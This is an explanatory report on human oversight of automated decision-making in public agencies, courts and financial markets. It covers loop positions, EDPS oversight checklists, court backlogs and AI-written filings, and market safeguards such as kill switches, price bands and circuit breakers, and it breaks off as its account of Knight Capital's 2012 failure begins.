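# Human oversight of automated markets, courts and public administration

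## What does it mean for a person to oversee an automated decision?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to reach a decision about a person, a firm or a transaction, with or without a human step. Trading firms use it to buy and sell shares, benefit agencies use it to settle claims, and some courts use it to inform or draft rulings. Much of it involves no artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Supervisor monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) covers both machine learning and programs that follow predefined rules. Human oversight means that people monitor such systems and step in when something goes wrong. People disagree about whether markets, courts and public agencies could run with little human involvement, and the answer depends partly on what oversight requires.

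Four kinds of software are used in automated decisions, and they go wrong in different ways. A fixed-rule program applies conditions that people wrote in advance, such as refusing housing benefit to anyone with savings above a set limit. An official who doubts the result can look up the rule. A statistical scoring model estimates a likelihood from past cases. A bank's credit model, for example, compares a new applicant with thousands of earlier borrowers and scores the risk of default. The score leads to a decision only once a person or another rule sets a cut-off. A language model generates text in reply to text, so a judge's clerk can give it a case file and get back a draft ruling, which may read well but misstate the evidence. An AI agent carries out a chain of actions towards a goal without step-by-step instructions. It might look up a claimant's record, email an employer about wages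 and then order the payment. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has written guidance for organisations that use agents. The announcement by the country's digital ministry (MDDI), *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), gives updating a customer database and making a payment as typical actions. An agent's mistake can therefore change a record or move money before anyone reads its output.

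### In, on and over the loop

The usual terms for oversight describe a person's position relative to a decision loop. A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop watches the system and can intervene or stop it. A human over the loop sets the system's goals and rules and reviews its overall results, but does not intervene in individual decisions. A decision is fully automated if no person considers the individual case before the decision takes effect, even if someone monitors the overall results.

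Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that a person in the loop and a person on the loop differ in their causal role, rather than in how close they are to the decision. No decision is issued until the person in the loop acts, whereas decisions keep being issued unless the person on the loop acts. Baum and Laux find this difference between two levels of an older automation scale. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto before going ahead. The scale treats this as just one more step, but when the official is ill or swamped, no decisions go out at level 5 and all of them go out at level 6.

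Not everyone uses these terms this way, partly because they come from several fields. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an action, and to machine learning, where the person's feedback helps train the model. "Human in command" is even less precise. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses it for people who determine how a system functions at a high level, which is close to "over the loop". *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) also gives humans in command the ultimate authority, but its example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects a system's predictions about a clinical trial, which looks much more like a gate.

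Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain in *Humanwashing* that writers and commentators use "human in the loop" to suggest safety without examining what the human does. The title is an analogy with "greenwashing". Their complaint is fair, and the remedy is to ask who sees the case in any given arrangement and who can still change the result.

### One benefit claim, three arrangements

Ana, an invented claimant, applies for housing benefit, which has an income limit of €1,200 a month. She earns €900 a month, but last year her employer also paid her €6,000 in back pay from the year before. Under the agency's rules, such back pay does not count as income. The agency's software, however, uses only the yearly total on her tax record, €16,800, and divides it by twelve to get €1,400 a month. It therefore classifies Ana as over the limit, even though she is entitled to the benefit.

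With a human in the loop, a caseworker receives Ana's file with the recommendation "refuse" and must approve or change it before any letter is sent. Whether the caseworker can judge the recommendation depends on what the screen shows. The €6,000 stands out if the monthly payslips are there, but if the screen shows only "€1,400, limit €1,200", the caseworker can stop the refusal without being able to tell whether it is right. Ana sees only the letter telling her the outcome.

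With a human on the loop, the software issues the refusal by itself, say at midnight. A supervisor watches the day's decisions on a dashboard that flags odd ones, and can pull any file before midnight. But an income above the limit is an ordinary reason for refusal, so no alert goes off, nobody opens Ana's file, and her case is in effect fully automated. A better design would compare the income she declared with the income on record and pass the conflict to a person, the kind of handover EDPS recommends for welfare claims. The midnight deadline matters more than the number of hours before it. Baum and Laux count even a slow, batched review as real-time if it can still change the output before the output takes effect.

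When people are only over the loop, no member of staff expects to see Ana's file. Managers chose the income limit and the data source, and they check refusal rates each month. They may notice that refusals among part-time workers have jumped, review a sample of cases, find the back-pay error and fix the program. The fix helps later claimants, but Ana's refusal stands unless the agency reopens old cases or she challenges it.

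Each arrangement can fail in its own way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) warns that a person in the loop may rubber-stamp decisions when there are too many to review, a person on the loop may lose vigilance or tire of alerts, and a person over the loop may discover harm to individuals too late. It recommends combining the three according to the stakes. Ana's agency could pay straightforward claims automatically and send every refusal to a caseworker, who would at least have seen her file. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar structure from the organisation's perspective, with one layer of people who correct single outputs, another who watch for patterns and redesign the system, and a third who enforce legal and contractual duties.

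AI agents are hard to fit into this scheme. If an agent handles Ana's claim in thirty small steps, a person who approves all thirty might as well do the work, and Darapaneni and colleagues consider it impossible to approve every action in a long task. Under the Singapore guidance that MDDI announced, organisations instead define significant checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval. Somebody then has to decide in advance which steps are significant, which is a decision made over the loop.

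### Supervision, accountability and appeal

"Oversight" often refers to three different safeguards. Supervision means watching, testing and correcting a system while it is in use, continuing the testing that should happen before launch. Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear the consequences. An appeal challenges a decision before a separate body that can overturn it. In human review, which falls short of an appeal, a person re-examines one automated decision, usually within the body that made it.

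Any of these can work while the others fail. If an analyst at Ana's agency discovers the back-pay error and corrects it, supervision has worked, but Ana still has no money. She also remains unpaid if the head of the agency answers for the error by explaining it to parliament and resigning. If Ana wins before a tribunal, she gets paid, but the next claimant with back pay gets the same refusal unless someone at the agency reads the ruling and changes the program. Darapaneni and colleagues observe that individual complaint procedures cope worst with harm that is small for each person but large in total, which is the kind a faulty program usually causes.

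Organisations are most tempted to confuse supervision with accountability, because the supervisor is easy to blame. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender whose AI agent proposes freezing customers' accounts. One employee reviews about 300 proposals a day, which leaves about a minute and a half for each in an eight-hour day. They argue that the lender is accountable for a wrongful freeze, and that the employee's approvals are evidence of a badly designed check. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a failure without the power or information to prevent it. No court has yet divided responsibility in such a case, so the argument remains a proposal about what the law should be.

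### What an overseer needs

Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor a system consciously and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. By that definition, a person who must approve every decision may not be overseeing anything, because someone who clicks "approve" all day is part of the process. A well-prepared monitor "on the loop", who can intervene but doesn't approve each decision, can protect people better.

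EDPS describes that preparation using four conditions from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) by Sterz and colleagues. The system must give the operator a means to override it, and the operator must have the information to evaluate its output, the freedom in practice to overrule it, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing risk for the people affected. EDPS adds expertise and enough time. In Ana's case, the caseworker would need to see the payslips, know the back-pay rule, have ten minutes to apply it, and have a manager who does not hold the override against her.

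EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, turns this into specific checks for institutions. EDPS wants the operator's task description to state the power to override. Operators should be able to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal if they suspect a systemic fault. They should have a maximum workload per shift and no other duties while they review. They should see plain-language reasons for each output, along with a confidence score, which measures how certain the system is. At least two people should independently check decisions with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. Institutions should also periodically test how staff decide without the software, and insert simulated errors to measure how quickly and accurately operators respond.

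The EDPS checklist is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance, though the law firm DLA Piper considers it useful well beyond them in *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026). Its main weakness is that the EDPS asks for "realistic" review times and a workload quota without proposing figures for either. An institution under pressure to clear a backlog may therefore decide that very short review times are realistic.

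The 2025 paper is blunter. In it EDPS describes twelve common assumptions about oversight as mistaken. Two concern the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Three concern the operators, whom people expect to know what to do, to be able to do it and to mean well. The remaining seven concern how people and software work together. People assume that

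- automation leaves human judgement untouched;
- a decision is no longer automated once a person supervises it;
- operators have the authority to decide;
- operators have working tools to override the system;
- a human and a machine together do better than either alone;
- explanations from the system improve oversight;
- oversight can make up for a poor system.

Oversight assumes that a person has the authority to change a decision, but formal authority may not be enough in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to change it. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In England, Durham police adopted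 a tool in 2017 that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating, so the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) advises organisations to treat a system as automated wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations. The underlying problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision.

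EDPS supports most of the twelve points with a single case, which can show that an assumption sometimes fails but not how often. The point about poor systems needs less evidence, because it follows from the logic of having a person check a system. Lisanne Bainbridge noted in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that organisations install a control system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. EDPS concludes in the checklist that a system should not be in use yet if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm.

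### Markets, courts and agencies

How far a person can meet these conditions depends on the field. Trading software can send and cancel an order before a human could read it, so requiring a person to approve each trade would end this kind of trading. Baum and Laux discuss a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. Nobody can intervene in the moment, but people can set the trigger distance beforehand and revise it later. Markets rely on comparable devices, such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move by a set amount, and kill switches, which stop an automated system or cancel all its pending orders at once.

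A court has more time than a stock exchange and, unlike an exchange, owes the losing side reasons from someone with the legitimate authority to judge. When a judge uses a reoffending score to help decide parole, the judge is in the loop and the score is one consideration among others. This arrangement is worth having only if the judge reasons about the case independently of the score, because a ruling that merely repeats the score doesn't give the losing side a judge's reasons.

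Public agencies must decide very large numbers of cases and treat like cases alike. Software helps with both, because it gives identical files identical answers, which two caseworkers cannot guarantee. But it also repeats its errors, so if it mishandles back pay, it does so for everyone who had back pay last year. Having people check every decision is expensive, since an agency that decides 2,000 claims a day needs about 42 full-time reviewers to spend ten minutes on each. Auditing one decision in ten, the rate that EDPS mentions as an example, takes four or five. EDPS accepts sampling as a practical way to handle such volumes, but notes that it happens after decisions have taken effect and that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed. In this example, 1,800 claimants a day fall outside the sample, and their only remaining safeguard is to complain.

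## Does the growing complexity of institutions make automation necessary?

Many people who favour automated decisions think institutions will have to adopt them because the work has become too much for people to handle. Max Weber, the German sociologist, made a similar argument about bureaucracy in *Economy and Society* (1922). He argued that bureaucracy spread because it was technically superior. States and firms had more work and harder work than before, and offices with trained officials, written rules and files did it faster and more predictably than part-time dignitaries could. Weber compared bureaucracy's advantage over older forms of administration to that of machines over handwork. In the modern version of the argument, automated systems have a similar advantage over human officials.

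The argument combines four claims, which in their strongest form run as follows.

- Volume: caseloads grow faster than budgets for staff, and people have a right to a decision within a reasonable time. Institutions must therefore spend less staff time on each case, and only software makes that possible.
- Speed: some events are over before a person can react, and a response that comes afterwards protects nobody. The response must therefore be automatic.
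- Complexity of rules: a correct decision takes account of every rule that applies, and there are now more rules than any official can hold in mind. Only software can therefore decide correctly.
- Arms race: citizens and firms use AI to produce claims and complaints at almost no cost. An institution that answers by hand falls further behind each month, so it must use AI too.

At most, these premises show that people cannot do the work without help. The conclusion that software should make the decisions requires a further argument.

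### Backlogs with and without AI

India's courts had more than 58 million pending cases in November 2026, according to Mohanty (2026) in *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*. Data For India's *Judicial pendency in India* puts the figure at 54 million at the end of 2025, 80% more than a decade earlier. Much of that increase came between 2019 and 2021, when the pandemic disrupted the courts and before people could draft claims with chatbots.

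India also has too few judges. Mohanty counts more than 7,300 vacancies in the district courts and nearly 300 in the High Courts. S. R. Singh, a retired High Court judge, told the newspaper that the authorities start looking for a successor only after a judge retires, and then take between one and nearly three years. India's backlog shows that cases can outgrow staff, but thousands of approved posts stood empty while it grew, so it does not show that people could not have handled the cases.

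Bavaria hired more staff for its administrative courts before their caseload rose. New cases increased 90%, from 30,388 in 2022 to 57,792 in 2025. The state government told the Bavarian parliament that the courts were well equipped for this because it had increased their staff by about 60% since 2016. That is the government's own assessment, but it shows that court budgets can grow along with caseloads.

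### Surges of AI-written claims

AI could make the volume problem much worse by making claims easier to write. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It defines "agentic flooding" as occurring when AI agents cause a surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a service. Its "agents" include ordinary chatbots, and in almost all of its cases people generate text with a chatbot and do the rest by hand.

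The researchers searched 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits and tax to freedom-of-information requests. A language model with web access proposed 2,288 services that might be affected. For most of these, models gathered evidence and reviewed it in up to five rounds, and a person made the final decision. A case had to meet three conditions: a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to submit, evidence that demand had changed, and a statement by an official or a reputable outside source that AI was involved. Fewer than one in twenty passed, leaving 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions. The largest group, with 19 cases, was courts and legal services.

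Requests had become longer or more complex in 76 of the 84 cases and more numerous in 50, with both changes in 42. One set of German court filings included letters of more than 4,000 pages. Government officials blamed AI in 58 cases, but they can be wrong about the cause, and they notice AI use more easily in chatbot prose than in a neatly completed form. Only 25 cases came with figures over time, and some of those figures began to rise before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Schmitz and colleagues therefore make no claim about how common such surges are or how much of the increase AI caused.

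Citing the news site Legal Tribune Online, they report that some of Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about benefits and social insurance, saw caseloads rise by 55% in 2025 and largely blamed AI-written claims. Nationally, ordinary claims rose by 10% and urgent applications by 47%, according to a judges' journal survey cited in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026). Judges in several cities told reporters that they were seeing more AI-written filings, but nobody keeps statistics on them. Social courts are also unusually exposed to such filings because claimants rarely pay costs and don't need a lawyer.

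Hardship may explain part of the rise. Sell (2026), in *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut*, discusses an expert report on disputes with Germany's jobcentres, which pay basic income support. Urgent court applications against them were 125% higher between January and July 2026 than in the same months of 2025, and the report gives growing financial pressure on poor households as one possible reason. Hardship and AI could both contribute, since losing its income gives a family a reason to sue and a chatbot makes suing easier. About a third of the court cases against jobcentres that ended in 2025 led to at least a partial correction, so many such claims have merit. If AI mainly adds bad claims, that share should fall as the number of cases rises, so it is more useful to track than the caseload alone.

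The social courts in Duisburg and Detmold, in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, coped with their workload in 2025. Urgent cases jumped in Duisburg, and the court's president thought AI was largely the reason. But Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) shows that the backlog grew by only 4.4% and the average duration fell from 14.8 to 13.65 months. In Detmold, new cases rose by 11%, but the court closed more cases than it received, according to Sozialgericht Detmold's *Geschäftsentwicklung des Sozialgerichts Detmold im Jahr 2025*. Across the state, Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) shows 66,308 new claims in 2025, about a quarter fewer than in 2018. The state's social courts closed 86,798 claims in 2019, far more than they received in 2025.

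Those statewide figures leave out urgent applications, and 2026 has been harder for the courts. In August, the president of the Federal Social Court warned in an interview with Rath (2026), *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, that urgent cases written with AI could block the courts. The problem may also be specific to social law. When members of the Bundestag asked about other branches of the courts, the federal government replied that it had no concrete findings of a current increase in AI-written filings.

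### Which services are most exposed?

Schmitz and colleagues list 13 risk factors in a matrix. Some affect how likely a surge is, and others affect how much damage it would do. A surge is more likely if capable AI is cheap and widely available, if the service's website is easy for software to use, if applying used to take a lot of effort, and if a successful application is worth a lot. Damage depends first on how quickly the agency can absorb extra work. The damage is greater where the law requires a full response to every request, where budgets assume that many eligible people will never apply, and where each successful application is expensive.

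Ana's housing benefit would score high on most of these. An objection to a refusal is written as free text, it could be worth hundreds of euros a month, and the agency usually has to answer it. A tax return is worth money too, but each person can file only one a year, which limits the surge. The matrix is a checklist drawn mostly from theory and earlier surges. The researchers have not placed their 84 cases in it or tested whether it predicts anything.

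The difficulty of using public services has been holding down demand for them. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by a third without any AI. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions bases its benefit budgets on past take-up, so if a chatbot helps more eligible people apply, the department will have more work and a larger bill than it planned for. But the law always allowed those extra claims. Calling them a flood treats it as normal for people not to claim what they are owed.

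### A queue and four remedies

Suppose a court receives and closes 1,000 cases a month, and filings then rise by 55% to 1,550 while the court still closes 1,000. The backlog grows by 550 cases a month, or 6,600 in a year. If the court takes cases in order, someone who files at the end of that year waits 6.6 months longer than before.

Suppose also that the court has 50 judges. Each closes 20 cases a month and spends seven hours on a case, three reading and sorting the file and four hearing the parties, deciding and writing the judgment. Claimants win at least part of their claim in a third of cases. The table compares four remedies, each used alone.

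| Remedy | Assumption | Backlog added in a year | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 28 more judges from the first month | None | Salaries and slow recruitment |
| Simpler rules | The agency makes none of the errors that claimants now win on | About 400 | Needs new law and may treat unusual cases crudely |
| Fees | A fee deters 550 filings a month, good and bad alike | None | About 2,200 claims a year that would have succeeded never reach the court |
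| Automated processing | Software halves the time judges spend reading and sorting | About 3,300 | Errors in the sorting may go unnoticed |

Hiring works in the table because the new judges start immediately. If they take a year to arrive, the court will have 6,600 extra cases by then and will need another 14 judges to clear them within two years.

The figure for simpler rules is a best case, since no reform removes every error and a surge of weak claims would have a lower success rate. It still shows how much of a court's work can begin in the agency. Sell reports that the agency's own errors or omissions were decisive in about half of the successful objections to jobcentre decisions in 2025. In the Justizministerkonferenz's *Neues Entschuldungsverfahren für redliche Schuldner* (2026), Germany's state justice ministers describe consumer insolvency as very complex and call for simplifying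 it as well as digitising it.

Rule changes can also reduce the caseload by closing off legitimate claims. In a resolution, the Justizministerkonferenz (2025) asked the federal government to consider limiting requests to reopen old benefit decisions, for example by setting a deadline or barring them once a court has ruled. Such limits would cut repeat filings. But if Ana learned two years later that the agency had miscounted her back pay, such a request might be her only way to get the money.

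Governments tend to turn to fees because they are quick to introduce. In November 2026 the ministers called for action against AI-written urgent applications, and the newspaper taz reported that a "protective fee" was possible. *Justizministerkonferenz 2026* (Schebitz, 2026) describes it as a personal contribution for AI-written applications. To charge only for those, courts would have to identify them, and they cannot yet do that well enough even to count them. If the fee applied to everyone, it would fall on people who are in court because they have no money. Schmitz and colleagues point out that many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications, and that fees may not shorten the filings people still make.

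Automation alone may help less than its supporters expect. Even if software halved reading time, the invented court would fall behind by about 280 cases a month. But with the software, it could keep up by hiring 11 more judges instead of 28, and judges would still decide every case.

Governments responded explicitly to the surges in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected. They introduced AI tools in 21 cases, fees or other obstacles in 14, and small changes to the service in 13. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some submissions to a public consultation by internet address. The researchers predict, based on earlier surges in demand, that available responses would probably stop most new ones, but they did not measure whether the responses in their own cases worked. They also warn that obstacles deter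 poorer and less digitally skilled people most, and that better service design takes years and is unlikely to be ready once a surge has begun.

A high volume of cases can make automation useful, but does not by itself make it necessary. When caseloads grow beyond what staff can handle, software can help close the gap, but so can hiring more staff or simplifying the rules.

### Speed

The claim that automation is necessary for speed is correct where harm can occur before a person can react, as in share trading, but it does not apply to most of the work of courts and agencies. A case that takes 13 months in Duisburg is slow because it waits in a queue, and more staff or fewer cases would shorten the wait. Urgent applications need a quick answer, but a judge still has time to read them.

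Institutions also set the pace of some of their own work. If an agency's software issues refusals at midnight, managers can delay them until noon so that a reviewer has the morning to look at them.

### Rules that no official can hold in mind

The theoretical case for the third claim comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in the phrase "only variety can destroy variety". If a system faces *D* disturbances and its regulator has *R* responses, there will be at least *D* divided by *R* different outcomes. This assumes that the same response never brings two different disturbances to the same outcome. A regulator with 40 responses to 1,200 kinds of disturbance leaves at least 30 different outcomes, although the goal is only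 one. By analogy, an agency that can respond in too few ways will get some kinds of case wrong.

Ashby's law does not require the regulator to be a machine. An agency can widen its range of responses by hiring specialists or buying software, or it can reduce the variety of cases it faces by merging categories and paying flat rates. It also often needs fewer responses than there are cases, because one response can suit many of them. For example, the same refusal letter is correct for everyone whose income is over the limit, whatever their jobs.

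Bureaucracy, as Weber described it, was already a way to handle more rules than one person could know. Each official knows one area, looks up the rest and passes unusual files to a colleague. Nobody at a tax office knows, or needs to know, the whole tax code. Division of labour fails mainly when rules from different areas interact, as when one payment counts as income for housing benefit but not for tax. Software is useful there because it can check both sets of rules at once, but an official can still read the result and decide.

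Automation can also make rules more complex. A rule that takes an official an hour to apply costs money every time, which gives lawmakers a reason to keep it simple. Software removes most of that cost. Suppose the law replaces Ana's single income limit with 288 limits, one for each combination of 12 regions, six household types and four age bands. A caseworker could still look these up in a table. But if the law also recalculated each limit every month from local rents and the past year's wages, no caseworker could check a decision by hand. The agency would then need its software, but only because the software had made such a law practical. This is an argument from incentives, and showing how strong the effect is would require comparing laws before and after automation.

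The American anthropologist Joseph Tainter described a broader version of this pattern in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988). Societies solve problems by adding officials, specialists and rules. The early additions bring large benefits, but later ones take more resources and achieve less, until the society struggles to respond to the next crisis. Supporters of automation can draw on Tainter, because software makes each extra rule cheaper for an agency to run. But claimants still have to understand the rules, and courts still have to settle disputes about them. Tainter's evidence comes from ancient societies such as the Western Roman Empire, so it is at most suggestive about a benefits agency.

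The claim that growing complexity makes automation necessary is the weakest of the four. Complex rules are a good reason to give officials software that finds and checks them, but lawmakers wrote the rules and can also simplify them.

### The arms race

Claimants and their lawyers adopt AI faster than courts do. *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of people who represent themselves in US federal civil cases, explains that anyone can start using a chatbot immediately, while a court must deal with procurement, ethics standards and doubts about reliability. Complaints that the study flagged as AI-written were dismissed more often, and their cases ended at earlier stages. Much of the extra work for courts may therefore come when they first check whether a claim can go ahead.

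Law firms have automated as well. In *Sachgerechte Rechtsanwaltsvergütung in zivilgerichtlichen Massenverfahren* (Justizministerkonferenz, 2026), Germany's justice ministers complain that mass claims still heavily burden the civil courts and that specialised firms produce the documents automatically, in part with AI. The judges' association NRV (2026) points out that courts must examine AI-written submissions carefully too.

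Unlike an ordinary competitor, a court has some control over how people may file. It can require a structured form, verify identities, limit filings per person and, where the law allows, penalise abuse. It also does not need AI to recognise excessive filing in extreme cases. beck-aktuell's *Mein Justizpostfach* (2026) reports that a Berlin court put a stop to one man's submissions after he had sent more than 180,000 pages through the German justice system's online mailbox.

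Limits of this kind need care because a cap that stops nuisance claims can also stop someone with a complicated life and several valid claims. NRV instead suggests an easy-to-use online route into the social courts, with help available. A guided form could ask Ana for her payslips and the date of her back pay, which would be more useful to the judge than twenty pages of chatbot text. The arms race claim is partly right, because institutions will probably need some AI to sort what they receive, but that does not mean AI must rule on the claims it helped write.

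### Processing and judgement

The parts of the four claims that hold up mostly support automated processing, in which software receives, sorts, checks and summarises information. They give less support to automated judgement, in which software decides what the facts are, what a rule means in a doubtful case and who wins. The German justice ministers keep to processing in the Justizministerkonferenz's *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten* (2026), where they say AI can help courts structure files and set the parties' arguments side by side.

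Software that only summarizes a case can still in effect decide it. If a summary leaves out Ana's back pay, a judge who relies on it can assess her claim no better than a caseworker who cannot see her payslips.

In *Economy and Society*, Weber describes the idea of a judge as a kind of vending machine that takes in the case papers and the fee and gives out a verdict, with reasons read mechanically from the legal code. Lawyers of the time angrily rejected the idea, but Weber suspected that the pursuit of efficiency would bring a thoroughly bureaucratic justice system close to it.

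Very high volume is the strongest argument for letting software judge. In the invented court, judges spend four hours on each case after the reading is done. Even if software did all the reading perfectly, 50 judges could close at most 1,750 cases a month, which would be enough for the surge to 1,550. If filings tripled to 3,000, the court would need about 36 more judges, fewer cases, or less human judgement in each case. The size of the queue is not enough to justify less human judgement, because that choice also depends on what people are owed when they go to court.

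## How do people stop a market that machines run?

Share trading is too fast for people to approve each order, so they control it mostly beforehand, by setting limits that software enforces. During trading, they may have only seconds or minutes to react, so they rely mainly on automatic stops. Afterwards, they can cancel some trades and change the rules.

### One order from strategy to settlement

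Suppose a firm's trading program is to buy 10,000 shares at about $25 each. People decide which prices or events should make the program buy and how it should split a large order into small ones. Before the program goes live in the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2016), known as RTS 6, requires the firm to test it away from live trading and check that it works with the exchange's systems. Staff must also set limits on the size of its orders and positions and on how many securities and trading venues it uses. A person chosen by senior management must then authorise the program, after which nobody has to approve anything in normal running.

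The firm's software checks each order the program produces before sending it. Under RTS 6, a price collar blocks orders too far from a set price, and other controls cap an order's value, its number of shares and the number of messages the firm sends. The system must also disable itself after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee turns it back on. Staff can let a blocked order through only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk team has checked it and a named person has authorised it.

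The US equivalent is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It makes brokers responsible for every order they send to an exchange, including their customers' orders. Their controls must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like duplicates or have an implausible price or size. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

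At the exchange, a program called a matching engine pairs the order with the best-priced offers to sell. No employee chooses who trades with whom. RTS 6 requires the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk team to watch its activity in real time, with alerts no more than five seconds after a problem occurs. The firm must also have a kill switch, and according to the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, the firm must be able to trigger it with a single decision. A kill switch cannot reverse a trade, so if the algorithm has already bought 6,000 of the 10,000 shares, the switch cancels the order for the other 4,000 but the firm still owns the 6,000.

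The trade then goes to a clearing house, which becomes the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer, so neither loses out if the other cannot pay. Smaller firms usually reach the clearing house through a larger firm. RTS 6 requires the larger firm to set limits on its clients' positions and monitor them as close to real time as possible. Its staff can ask for more collateral or stop serving a client, but they do so after the trade.

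People are therefore on the loop while the program trades and over the loop when they set its limits. How well this works depends on the limits they choose and whether anyone checks them. ESMA (2026) issued new guidance on algorithmic trading to national supervisors because their practices had diverged, including on pre-trade controls and testing.

### Price bands and circuit breakers

A firm's controls cover only its own orders, but many firms can make the same mistake at once or react to each other. Exchanges therefore also have stops that apply to everyone.

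In the US, each share can trade only within a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes, under a system called "limit up, limit down" (LULD). The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the rules. For large companies' shares above $3, the band is 5% either side of the average, and it doubles in the last 25 minutes of the day. For most other shares above $3, it is 10%. If a large company's share has averaged $25, it can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. When the lowest offer to sell reaches $23.75, trading in the share pauses for five minutes unless someone buys at that price or the seller cancels within 15 seconds.

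Because the band moves with the average, it stops sudden falls but not slow ones. A share could lose 30% over a day in small steps without triggering a pause. The committee counted 10,763 pauses in 2025, about 43 per trading day and 22.5% more than in 2024. Only 11.1% of the countdowns ended in a pause. In the rest, trading returned to normal within 15 seconds.

Market-wide circuit breakers limit the size of a fall instead. They measure how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, has dropped since the previous day's close. The rules, as Federal Register (2020) sets them out, have three levels:

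| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

If the index closed at 6,000 the day before, market-wide circuit breakers halt trading at 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. Nobody at an exchange has to judge on the day whether a fall is serious enough. The system began as a pilot, and the SEC made it permanent in March 2022 with its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022). Certain member firms must take part in a test at least once a year, according to NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026).

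### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

US markets were already nervous on May 6, 2010, because of bad economic news from Europe. That afternoon, one institution used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010). These contracts, called E-Minis, rise and fall with the S&P 500. Bart Chilton was a commissioner at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. CFTC and SEC staff published their joint final report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September.

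The program's instructions were the problem because they set a target of selling 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, as WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains. High-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, first bought the contracts and then began selling them, often to each other. That raised the volume, so the program sold faster. For example, if volume rose from 20,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, the program would increase its sales from 1,800 to 4,500 a minute, even if the number of real buyers hadn't grown.

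By 2:45 p.m. the institution's program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's software paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, selling pressure had eased, more buyers came in and prices began to recover. The program kept selling until 2:51, while prices rose.

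One event cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery. But the original seller's program was still selling as prices rose, so the recovery did not depend on someone finding and stopping it. Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening, so other traders' software probably responded first, as new buy orders arrived.

The pause applied only to futures, and the worst prices in individual shares came afterwards. Many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell had systems that stopped trading automatically when prices fell sharply, so that staff could assess the situation. This protected each firm but left fewer buyers in the market. Some shares sold for a penny, and according to the final report, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

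The SEC approved the first single-stock circuit breakers in June 2010. They halted trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Today's price bands, which later replaced them, prevent trades beyond the limit, whereas the 2010 breakers acted only after the price had moved.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

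Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's failure on 1 August 2012 to an update of its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

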